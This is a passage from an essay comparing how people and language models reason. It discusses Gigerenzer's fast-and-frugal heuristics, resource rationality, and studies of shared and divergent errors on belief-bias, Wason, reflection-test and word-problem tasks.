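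Finally, if every forward pass is Type 1 processing, then so is every step of a chain of thought, including the step that starts a check of the answer. A supporter of the mapping could say that Type 2 processing is just a series of Type 1 steps with a record of the results. That may even be true of people, but it abandons the difference in kind between the two types that Evans and Stanovich defend, and comes close to their critics' view.

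## When is it rational to rely on heuristics?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who denies that there are two types of thinking, argues that people are often right to rely on heuristics, and that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information. If he is right, critics can't treat the use of heuristics as a defect in itself, in people or in language models.

A baseball player chasing a high ball could, in theory, calculate where it will land from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind. Instead, he can watch the ball and adjust his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, which takes him to where the ball will land. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) call this the gaze heuristic. It uses a single variable and works if the ball is already high in the air.

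Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment. On this view, whether a heuristic is good depends on where people use it.

Whether it is rational to use a heuristic is a separate question from whether using it counts as reasoning. Dogs also catch Frisbees by keeping a constant angle between themselves and the Frisbee. We can agree that this is a good rule for a dog without deciding whether the dog reasons.

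### Three ways to compare two cities

To test heuristics against other methods, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, chose a question with a checkable answer: which of two German cities has more inhabitants? Someone who doesn't know can use cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top division. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives in the cases where it favours one of the cities:

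validity = correct inferences / possible inferences

When only one of two large German cities had a top-division football team, that city was larger in 87% of pairs, so the football cue has a validity of 0.87. The table compares two invented cities on four real cues, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was once an exposition site | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
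| Has a top-division football team | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| Is on the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a university | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

The take-the-best heuristic goes through the cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that favours either city. The exposition cue doesn't help, because neither city was an exposition site. The football cue favours City A, so take-the-best picks City A and ignores the railway and the university.

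Tallying ignores the validities and counts the cues in each city's favour. City B wins by two to one.

A weighted sum weights each cue by its validity. City A scores 0.87 and City B scores 0.78 + 0.71 = 1.49, so City B wins again.

In a weighted sum, several weak cues can together outweigh a strong one, unless the weights fall steeply enough. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so the weighted sum always agrees with take-the-best, which uses only the most important cue that distinguishes the options. In an environment where cues differ that much in importance, someone who stops at the first useful cue chooses as well as someone who weighs them all.

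Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different amounts about the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and tested them on all 3,403 pairs. They also tested multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the best-fitting weights for the cues and allows for overlaps between them. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best got 65.8% of the answers right, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Their accuracy was nearly equal, but take-the-best used less than a third of the information.

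### Tests in 20 environments

Gigerenzer's group then repeated the comparison on 20 data sets, including one for predicting which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Ten of the sets came from a textbook on regression, so the group is less likely to have picked problems to suit simple rules. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. The table, from Todd and Gigerenzer, includes a heuristic called Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

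| Method | Cues used (of 7.7 on average) | Correct on data already seen | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while that of take-the-best fell by only four. Many decision theorists had expected regression to do better on new data. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences of experts to guess the result, the typical answer was that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse.

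These results show what people could achieve with take-the-best, but they don't show that anyone uses it. The double-standard argument depends on people using heuristics, and the evidence that they do is mixed. When people in the group's experiments had to look up cues one at a time, some searched as take-the-best predicts, especially under time pressure. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that many others seemed to use more complex strategies or fitted no clear category.

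The evidence is stronger for a simpler rule, the recognition heuristic, by which someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. People's choices matched this rule in about 90% of cases. They still matched it in 92% after the researchers had taught them facts suggesting that some of the cities they recognised were small.

### Why ignoring information can help

A method that learns from examples can go wrong because it is too simple to capture the real pattern, or because it treats accidents in the examples as part of the pattern. Statisticians separate these sources of error:

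total error = bias² + variance + noise

When a method learns from many different samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between the true pattern and the average of the patterns it learns. Its variance is how much those patterns differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the data that nobody could predict.

Suppose one method of predicting temperature has a bias of 2 degrees and a variance of 1, and a more flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9. Ignoring noise, which is the same for both, the biased method has a mean squared error of 2² + 1 = 5 and the unbiased one has a mean squared error of 9.

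Gigerenzer and Brighton use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to show that a simpler model can predict better than a more complex one. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days. Curves with more bends followed the sample more closely, but those with many bends predicted the other days badly. A fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted best. They also invented a climate whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. There, a polynomial of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true pattern.

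Take-the-best gains its advantage in the same way, through lower variance, because it ranks each cue separately and ignores how the cues overlap. The advantage can't come from lower bias, since nearly all the rival methods can reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best gives. When Gigerenzer and Brighton made it take the overlaps into account, it fitted the known data better, but its predictions became only about as accurate as those of its rivals.

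They also built an environment in which this modified version beat the original, even though the original had no bias there. So ignoring the overlaps can fail, though it often works well in real environments when there are few examples to learn from.

### Doing well with limited time

Gigerenzer's results are surprising because the heuristic would be worth using even if people had unlimited time and energy. A more familiar defence of heuristics is that people don't have time for anything better. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea in 2020 under the name "resource rationality". They consider a strategy rational if it makes the best use of a person's limited resources, weighing the time and effort that thinking takes against the value of a good answer.

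Suppose a shopper can estimate a total in 2 seconds and be right 90% of the time, or calculate it in 8 seconds and be right 99% of the time. If a right answer earns 10 points and each second subtracts half a point, estimating scores 9 − 1 = 8 points on average and calculating scores 9.9 − 4 = 5.9. If a right answer earns 100 points, calculating scores 95 and estimating scores 89.

Todd and Gigerenzer had earlier rejected theories of this general kind because a mind that weighed the costs and benefits of every further step would need more knowledge and computation than one with no limits. A defender can reply that the researcher does the weighing, and the shopper only has to have acquired a habit whose benefits outweigh its costs in the researcher's calculation.

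The philosopher Brett Karlan uses resource rationality to defend everyday human thinking. In *Reasoning with heuristics* (2021), he argues that heuristics often give limited reasoners the most accurate conclusions they can reach. He also argues that accuracy is the overriding rational good in such cases, so using heuristics often makes these reasoners as rational as they can be. He calls this a local rational maximum, meaning that greater rationality is possible, but not for these reasoners.

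When a person decides whether to use a heuristic, the alternative is her own flawed attempt at something better. A perfect calculation from all the evidence isn't an option, because she would make mistakes in it. Karlan thinks an ideal adviser who knew what she can and can't do would often tell her to use the heuristic.

But doing one's best may only be an excuse. Someone who serves a guest petrol because he can't tell it from gin may have done his best, but he has still failed. Karlan replies that heuristics are also quite accurate by an objective standard, at least in environments that suit them.

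He doesn't accept every claim made for heuristics. He thinks the recognition heuristic is mainly useful for guessing when one has to answer and can't look anything up. Two later studies failed to replicate a well-known result that people could match professional investors by picking companies they had heard of.

Karlan also concedes that heuristics are less robust than ideal rules. A correct deduction from true premises gives a true conclusion in any environment. The recognition heuristic works quite well for comparing New York with Dallas, but Karlan cites work in which Americans did worse comparing Dallas with Stockholm, because how often they hear of a city depends on where they live.

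An opponent can also change the environment on purpose. In a commentary published with Todd and Gigerenzer's article, the philosopher Colin Allen pointed out that someone who knows he judges cities by whether they have a university can ask him about pairs for which that cue is wrong. He suggested that logic and probability may be worth the effort against people who could exploit one's shortcuts.

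### Who chooses the heuristic?

If every heuristic suits only some environments, people need many heuristics and some way of choosing among them. Gigerenzer and his colleagues call this collection an "adaptive toolbox". Choosing a heuristic can't require a long calculation, or the heuristics would no longer save effort. If people choose by using another heuristic, a full account also has to explain how they came to have that one.

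Todd and Gigerenzer wrote in 2000 that they had not yet addressed how the mind selects a heuristic for a particular problem. They noted that each heuristic suits only some tasks, which narrows the choice. Siegler's account of how children decide whether to count or recall a sum shows that a simple rule can sometimes make this choice, but his account covers only one small set of methods.

A deeper difficulty is explaining how anyone could acquire a good toolbox of heuristics. With 30 possible heuristics, there are 2³⁰ toolboxes, more than a billion, and a good one has to work across many situations. A large number of options doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Thirty names have more than 10³² possible orders, but a person can alphabetize them in a few minutes. A problem is called intractable when every method of solving it takes an impractical amount of work once the problem gets large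 enough.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that resource rationality and the adaptive toolbox leave the problem of intractability unsolved. These theories explain how thinking can be easy by assuming that evolution has already equipped people with the right strategies, which moves the hard problem from the person to evolution. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) argues that this difficulty threatens the appealing idea that people ought to use simple heuristics because they can and because doing so gives them accurate answers with little effort.

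Evolution can't be the only source of the tools, since nobody inherited the football cue. In another commentary on the précis, Thom Baguley and Ian Robertson argue that people also learn new heuristics by solving problems, and Todd and Gigerenzer mention imitation and word of mouth. But a learner also has to find good tools, and has only one lifetime to do it. The best reply is probably that neither evolution nor learning has to find the best toolbox, only one that is good enough. Defenders of the theory then have to explain how evolution and learning find a good enough toolbox, and they can no longer assume that people have the right heuristics.

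### Does this defence cover language models?

A language model's bag of heuristics can't be called rational on the same grounds as take-the-best, because the two combine evidence differently. Take-the-best lets a single cue decide, while Llama3-8B adds up the contributions of many rules, so several weak rules can outweigh a strong one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein contrast neural networks with take-the-best for this reason.

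The evidence for take-the-best therefore counts, if anything, against the bag of heuristics, because weighted sums were among the methods that take-the-best beat. In a reanalysis published in 2006, Brighton found that take-the-best also predicted city sizes better than a three-layer neural network. But those methods learned from at most a few dozen cities. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, and variance matters less as examples accumulate, so the result is weak evidence about these models.

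Ignoring information is also unlikely to help in arithmetic. Having a football team is an uncertain sign of a city's size, but 36 + 59 contains everything needed to find the answer, and the school method gets it right every time. No heuristic can be more accurate than that, whether a person or a component of a network uses it. Variance can still affect how well a network learns to add from examples, but it isn't a reason to prefer a heuristic for anyone who already has an exact method.

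Resource rationality is a better defence in this case. A model that has to answer in one forward pass has only a fixed number of layers. If applying many rough rules in parallel is the best such a network can do, it is a local maximum in Karlan's sense. Llama3-8B's 97% accuracy on additions fits this idea but doesn't establish it, since a network of the same size might do better. The defence no longer holds when the model is allowed to write out its steps or use a calculator, just as it doesn't hold for a shopper who can use the calculator on her phone.

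### Fitted to what?

Whether a model's heuristics are ecologically rational also depends on whether its environment is taken to be the text it was trained on or the questions people now ask it. During its main phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token, whether or not the text is true. A heuristic that predicts a common mistake fits the training text well, but it doesn't suit a user who wants the right answer.

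For sums, predicting what people write usually means predicting the correct answer, because most of the sums people write down are correct. The rules in Llama3-8B are also unlikely to be copied from human habits. For example, no teacher recommends the rule about remainders after dividing by 50. Training probably produced such rules because they helped the model predict correct answers.

Mukherjee and Chang drew a similar distinction in 2024. They call a model's use of a heuristic "instrumental" if the model has learned when the shortcut is worth taking, and "mimetic" if it has absorbed the shortcut from human data and applies it everywhere. They apply the term "heuristic" to the whole model's answers, not to its components. They tested for these heuristics with variants of the Linda problem, in which a description of Linda leads many people to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank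 teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

When the researchers changed little more than Linda's name, the model never made this mistake in 100 trials. In another version, the model read a paragraph about someone's interest and had to say whether its author was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have both that occupation and the interest. It chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely, in 73% of trials, and in 96% when the question was about who had written the paragraph. It corrected itself after a reminder that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one.

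Mukherjee and Chang see this as evidence of mimetic absorption. They report that in a different task, a game in which players must reason about each other's choices, models calculated fully when they could and switched abruptly to simple heuristics when the load became too great. They consider this switch instrumental.

The distinction is useful, but the Linda results fit it badly. A mimetic heuristic should appear everywhere, yet when the question was whether a particular AI model or just some AI model had written the text, the mistake appeared in more than half the trials for the names GPT-3 and GPT-4 and never for the five others. The test also can't show where the heuristic came from. A network that learns to predict what people write may judge by resemblance because people do, which itself helps it predict their writing, or because resemblance is a good guide to what comes next in a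 text.

These results describe models from 2024. Developers have since made much more use of training that rewards models for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems. This training should favour rules that produce correct answers over rules that only match what people write.

Learning heuristics by imitation wouldn't set models apart from people, who learn the rule of fives from teachers and proverbs from their parents. A rule can also suit its environment or not, regardless of where it came from.

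### Rational to use, but is it reasoning?

Todd and Gigerenzer describe a rule for sorting heart attack patients that uses at most three questions. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the risk is high. Otherwise, patients under 62.5 years old are at low risk. For older patients, the risk depends on whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. The rule classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

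A doctor or a machine in the emergency room could follow this rule, and it would be equally rational to rely on either. Yet many people would say the doctor is reasoning, while few would say so of a device that turns on a red light when blood pressure falls below 91. The quality of the rule can't explain this difference, because both follow the same rule.

Someone can also reason when it isn't rational to do so, for example by spending three hours of an evening weighing 40 facts about two restaurants before choosing one.

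Some ecologically rational heuristics break the rules of logic. The Minimalist heuristic can imply that one city is larger than a second, the second larger than a third, and the third larger than the first. Todd and Gigerenzer accept this because they judge heuristics by speed, accuracy and how little information they need, not by consistency. Minimalist would not count as reasoning under the strict definition, which requires valid steps, however accurate its predictions were.

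Karlan counts the use of heuristics as reasoning because he defines reasoning as a transition, according to a rule, from beliefs or similar states to a conclusion. He acknowledges that some philosophers also require the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, and he says they can replace "reasoning" with "rule-based transitions" throughout his paper. His defence of heuristics works with either term, so it can't settle whether using them is reasoning. Under his definition, whether a language model's use of heuristics is reasoning depends on whether any of its internal states are enough like beliefs, and we can't determine that from its score on a set of arithmetic problems.

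## Do people and models make the same errors on the same tasks?

A score reveals little about how someone solved a set of problems, but the wrong answers can reveal more. A child who says that 36 + 59 is 85 has probably forgotten to carry the 1. If people and models rely on similar heuristics, they should make similar errors on the same problems. Defenders of models often cite mistakes that people also make, while critics cite mistakes that no sensible person would make. To test either claim, researchers have to give people and models the same problems under similar conditions.

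### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured it in the 1983 experiments that included the argument about cigarettes and addiction. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument.

| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
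|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

People accepted more valid than invalid arguments in both columns, so they did respond to logic. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity also made more difference when the conclusion was unbelievable (46 points, compared with 18), perhaps because people look harder for a flaw in an argument when they dislike its conclusion.

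Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested models for the same bias in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), and added human participants in 2023. They gave 625 people one question of each of three types. Another 360 people received a bonus if they got the hardest type right. Five models, all from 2023 or earlier, answered the same newly written questions.

In the easiest type of task, people and models chose the ending of a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both nearly always chose the logical ending, that seas are smaller than puddles, even though it is false in the real world.

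People and models both did worse on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises. People and all five models also showed belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. For example, people usually notice that "All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors" is invalid, but they are more likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students write essays. In three of the models, as in people, an argument's validity affected judgments more when its conclusion was unbelievable. People and models also tended to get the same individual arguments wrong.

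Lampinen and colleagues use these results to make a version of the double-standard argument. Earlier researchers had found that models solve word problems with "simple heuristics", and asked whether the models were "actually reasoning". In asking this, they assumed that reasoning depends only on the form of an argument, as algebra does. By this standard, the people who accepted the essay argument weren't reasoning either.

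Models don't share all of people's difficulties with syllogisms, though. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) found that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family were more logical than people. Even the largest made some of the same mistakes as people. For instance, the order in which a syllogism mentioned its terms affected their answers, although it has no bearing on which conclusions follow.

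### Four cards

The hardest questions came from the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3 instead. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show a beer, a soda, and the ages 25 and 16.

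Lampinen and his colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so a guess is right 17% of the time, and people as a group did no better than chance, even with the bonus. The slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, although this difference was statistically uncertain for two of the five models.

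People's and models' wrong answers were less alike. People tended to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule. Models did this less often but were more likely to choose a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as F. This contrast depends partly on the scoring, which adjusted each answer's probability for how likely the model was to give that answer without seeing the question. Without this adjustment, the models' mistakes sometimes looked more like people's.

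Newer models mostly no longer make the mistake people make on the selection task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were more accurate than a human control group on this task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

But the same models showed signs of another human bias, the availability heuristic, on questions about how common certain words are. In the best-known example, people say that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K come to mind more easily. A model might make the same mistake for a different reason, since it processes text as tokens rather than letters and has no direct access to a word's third letter.

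### Trick questions

The bat-and-ball problem is so well known that a model may have memorised the answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, therefore wrote 50 new versions of each of the three problem types in Frederick's reflection test. In one of them, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. The researchers tested ten OpenAI models and 455 people, each of whom saw one problem of each type.

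| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Still earlier models mostly gave answers that no person would give, such as "a lot". So the human-like error appeared as models began to understand the questions and disappeared as they improved further.

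ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its steps, but it didn't depend on them. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, it still got 88% right and gave the tempting answer 10% of the time. In people, this would suggest good intuitions developed through practice, and another experiment suggests that practice can work for models too. Davinci-003 got none of the bat-and-ball problems right without examples, but 78% right after 30 solved examples in the prompt. One formula solves every such problem, so the model may have learned only that formula, a rule as narrow as the one behind the mistake.

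Memorised formulas help less with questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah. In a set of 50 varied questions like this, people missed the false assumption 64% of the time and davinci-003 72% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 caught it 88% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a summary by Nicolas Yax and colleagues of their 2024 study, describes the same progression on new versions of the reflection test and the Linda problem. The first models gave no sensible answers, later ones made the same mistakes as people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. But few of the dozen or so models, at any stage, gave correct answers and tempting wrong ones at rates close to people's. The problems that were hardest for people were also not always the hardest for models. If both used the same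 shortcut, the same problems should be hard for both. The scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed when the team retested them a few months later, so a result for a commercial model may not last.

Human-like mistakes were also in the minority in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, a 2024 study that used classic tests of bias. GPT-3.5 made them more often than any other model in the study, but in only 21.7% of cases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the latest commercial models no longer made the usual mistakes on classic tests. The paper suggests that the models may recognise the familiar wording, in which case the tests no longer measure how they reason.

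### Biden, Trump and Ohio

A less familiar task is a better test of a recent model. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, reused a study in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 of these people, telling it the person's age, gender, education and home state. Each person and each run gave 78 probabilities.

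Some combinations of probabilities are inconsistent whatever one thinks of the candidates. Biden can't be more likely to win both Ohio and Michigan than to win Ohio, a rule people break in the Linda problem. He also can't be less likely to win at least one of the two states than to win Ohio.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "both" above at least one of the single events | 58.5% | 18.8% |
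| Of these, rated "both" above each single event | 37% | 0.5% |
| Rated "either" below at least one of the single events | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 100% and a state's two probabilities added together | 25 points | 0.004 points |

GPT-5 made some of the human mistakes, but it almost never made the more serious version in the second row. Its sums in the last row may be near-perfect partly because the researchers let it see its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it could subtract Biden's chance in Ohio from 100 to get Trump's. But people also answered those six questions together, and their sums were still off by 25 points on average.

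The people who often made the first mistake were no more likely to make the one about "either" (the correlation was 0.03). Across GPT-5's runs, the correlation was 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism may produce both mistakes in GPT-5, though they warn that the correlation may be an artefact of its low error rates. Half of the runs also used one set of three states and half used another, and the set strongly affected how often GPT-5 made each mistake. Pooling the two halves would produce a correlation even if the mistakes were unrelated within each half.

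The conditions weren't quite equal either. People and GPT-5 were both told to give their first impressions, but GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which lets it work through intermediate steps before answering.

### Children's mistakes in word problems

Arithmetic offers a more specific test, because psychologists know which features of a problem make it harder for children. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal and colleagues (2024) tested whether three of these features also make problems harder for models. For each feature, they generated 500 pairs of problems that differed only in that feature. They made 23 comparisons per feature, using Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT models with and without a chain of thought.

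The first effect comes from misleading words. Suppose Alice has 5 apples, and the question is how many Bob has. "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" correctly suggests subtraction. "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" means the same thing but suggests addition, and children make more mistakes with it. Models did too, and the difference was significant in 20 of the 23 comparisons. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 Turbo got 90% of the straightforward versions right and 72% of the misleading ones.

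For arithmetic word problems, one clear human heuristic to compare models against is "if the problem says 'more', add". Research on college students found that weaker problem-solvers often go straight from words like "more" to a calculation, while stronger ones first form a picture of the situation.

Writing out steps usually made the models more accurate but widened the gap. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the gap grew from 3 points to 28. This may be partly because the model solved only about one in eight problems without steps, which left little room for a gap.

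The second effect is that children find it easier to work out how many apples Alice has left after giving 3 to Bob than to compare how many apples each has, although both problems need the same subtraction. Nearly all the models also found the comparison harder.

The models did not show the third effect, from carrying. The subtractions 745 − 213 and 781 − 249 both equal 532, but only the second requires borrowing, which Opedal and colleagues count as a kind of carrying. Children and adults both find problems that involve carrying harder. Among the models, only one comparison in 23 showed a significant difference. GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.6% on both kinds of problem, too high to show an effect, but Mistral 7B scored 72.4% without a carry and 72.0% with one.

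Psychologists explain the human effect partly by working memory, because a person has to remember the carried digit while doing something else. The mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B has no such step. But the way a model splits numbers into tokens can't fully explain the missing effect. Llama 3 represents 781 as one token, while Llama 2 splits it into digits and still had no consistent trouble with carrying. In Hu and Wang's comparison of thinking times, carrying made a reasoning model write more, so it may add steps without reducing accuracy.

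All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers tested no children and instead compared the models with effects others had published, so they could tell whether the models showed an effect but not whether it was as large as in a classroom.

### A kiwi that is too small

Critics often cite a different mistake as proof that models don't reason. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems in which they could change the names and numbers. Accuracy varied from one version of a problem to the next, and fell when only the numbers changed. In a further test, they added a detail that had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the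 five small kiwis. Across these problems, accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

Children also use numbers they should ignore. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. 76 of them calculated an age instead of objecting. In 1984, K. Denise Muth found that American sixth-graders solved fewer word problems correctly when the problems contained unnecessary information.

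These studies show that people make this mistake too, but they don't provide a matched test. The Apple team tested no people, and the children solved different problems under different conditions. We can't tell from these results whether adults would lose 2 points or 20 on the kiwi problem. Some adults might subtract the small kiwis because they assume a teacher wouldn't mention them without a reason.

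That excuse doesn't apply to every distraction. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding a remark such as "cats sleep for most of their lives" to a mathematics problem could more than double a reasoning model's chance of getting it wrong. Most adults would probably ignore such a remark, but that study also tested only models.

### When one side gets more help

Another dispute concerns a 2022 study in which Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested both people and language models on nested clauses. They used sentences such as "The dogs that the man near the trees watches bark", where the reader has to match "bark" to "dogs" across two other nouns. Millière and Rathkopf criticised the study because the people had training and the models had none.

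In 2023, Lampinen gave the models a few examples, and they then did as well as people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on. He also re-examined the human results and found that people may have been guessing on the hardest sentences before they had practised.

Even with equal instructions, the same task can require different things of people and models. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and models such puzzles in a made-up alphabet. If the alphabet begins x, l, k, w, for example, then "x l k" should change to "x l w". People still did well, but the models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

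Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that a solver has to count positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as code execution. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to track positions but can look back at the printed alphabet, so the demand may hardly affect them.

This reply is plausible, but it needs evidence from the wrong answers. If a model outputs "move the last letter forward one place" and then picks the wrong letter, it has identified the rule but miscounted. Answering "x l l", because l follows k in the ordinary alphabet, is a different mistake, in which the model has fallen back on a familiar order. Only the second mistake supports Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion, and a score that counts both as wrong doesn't distinguish between them.

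### Which errors do they share?

The table sorts the main results from studies that tested both sides or looked for a known human effect in models.

| Error | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared, at least for a time** | | |
| Accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions | Yes | Yes, in models up to 2023 |
| Giving the tempting answer on reflection tests | Yes | GPT-3 yes, GPT-4 rarely |
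| Adding because the problem says "more" | Yes | Yes, in models up to 2024 |
| **Mainly human** | | |
| Making more mistakes when a sum needs a carry | Yes | No |
| Rating "both" above each single event | Often | Almost never (GPT-5) |
| **Mainly in models** | | |
| Giving answers unrelated to the question | Rarely | Yes, in the earliest models |
| Failing letter puzzles in a made-up alphabet | Less often | Yes, in models up to 2024 |

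The last group is probably too short, because most of these researchers looked in models for errors already known in humans. That method works well for finding shared errors but is poor at finding new ones, as Opedal and colleagues say of their own study. They mention one candidate from other work, that models calculate more accurately with numbers that appear often in their training text.

### Why a shared error proves little

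Language models learn from text that people wrote, so when they make the same errors as people, the cause could always be that text rather than similar reasoning. Opedal and colleagues checked three public collections of word problems and found 15 comparisons with straightforward wording but only 3 with misleading wording, and about 260 problems about giving and receiving but only 18 about comparing. A model trained on such text would have seen the fewest examples of the problems that children find hard, so it could make the same errors as children even if it didn't solve the problems as they do.

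Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. To update the odds that people and a model use the same mechanism, we multiply them by a ratio:

P(shared error | same mechanism) / P(shared error | different mechanisms)

The more easily a model could have learned an error from text, the weaker the evidence that it shares a mechanism with people who make the same error. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose we start with a 20% chance that the mechanisms are the same, and that the same mechanism would produce the shared error 90% of the time. If different mechanisms would produce it only 30% of the time, seeing the error raises the chance to 43%. If they would produce it 80% of the time because the model was trained on human text, the chance rises only to 22%.

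Models sometimes show the same effects as people even when the usual human cause can't apply. People respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. GPT-3 has no hands, but *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) reports that it showed this effect in a text version of the experiment. The paper reports no sign in GPT-3 of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. It also discusses whether the shared effects come from imitation or arose independently in GPT-3.

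A match between people and models is better evidence when it involves something that people seldom write down. Lampinen and his colleagues found that models were less confident about the syllogisms that people took longer to answer, even after allowing for the type of argument and whether the answer was right. Text rarely records how long someone spent on a syllogism, so a model can hardly have copied the pattern directly. But confusing wording could slow people down and make a model less confident for unrelated reasons. The researchers suggest changing a model's training data and seeing which biases remain. If a model trained on text without people's logical mistakes still favoured believable conclusions, imitation of those mistakes couldn't be the cause.

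An error that people make but a model doesn't can be more informative than one they share, because its absence is evidence against any mechanism that predicts it. If a model added in columns and kept the carried digit in a small, unreliable memory, carrying should make it less accurate. Carrying didn't reduce accuracy in the models that Opedal and colleagues tested, so those models probably don't add this way. They could still use the school method with a memory that never loses the carried digit.

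## Can people and models set heuristics aside and follow a procedure?

The most common reason for rejecting the comparison is that people can set their heuristics aside. An adult who gets 36 + 59 wrong in her head can notice the error and correct it on paper, but critics say a language model has no comparable fallback. The claim about people and the claim about models both need testing.

### What does the paper do?

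In 1986, David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, who were building early neural networks as models of the mind, suggested that a mind working mainly by matching patterns manages to do mathematics with the help of paper.

Few people can look at 36 × 59 and see the answer. But someone who writes one number above the other only has to recognise that 9 × 6 is 54, write the 4 and carry the 5. She then looks at the page again, recognises that 9 × 3 is 27, and adds the 5 to get 32. Each time she looks, she has an easy problem to solve, and what she writes sets up the next one. She ends up with 324 and 1,800 on the page, and adds them to get 2,124. With practice, people can imagine the page instead of writing on it.

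If this is right, a person who uses the column method is still matching patterns, only simpler ones in a fixed order. The method is an algorithm, but she carries it out with the same abilities that produce her guesses. A model that writes a chain of thought might work in a similar way, using the text it writes as she uses paper.

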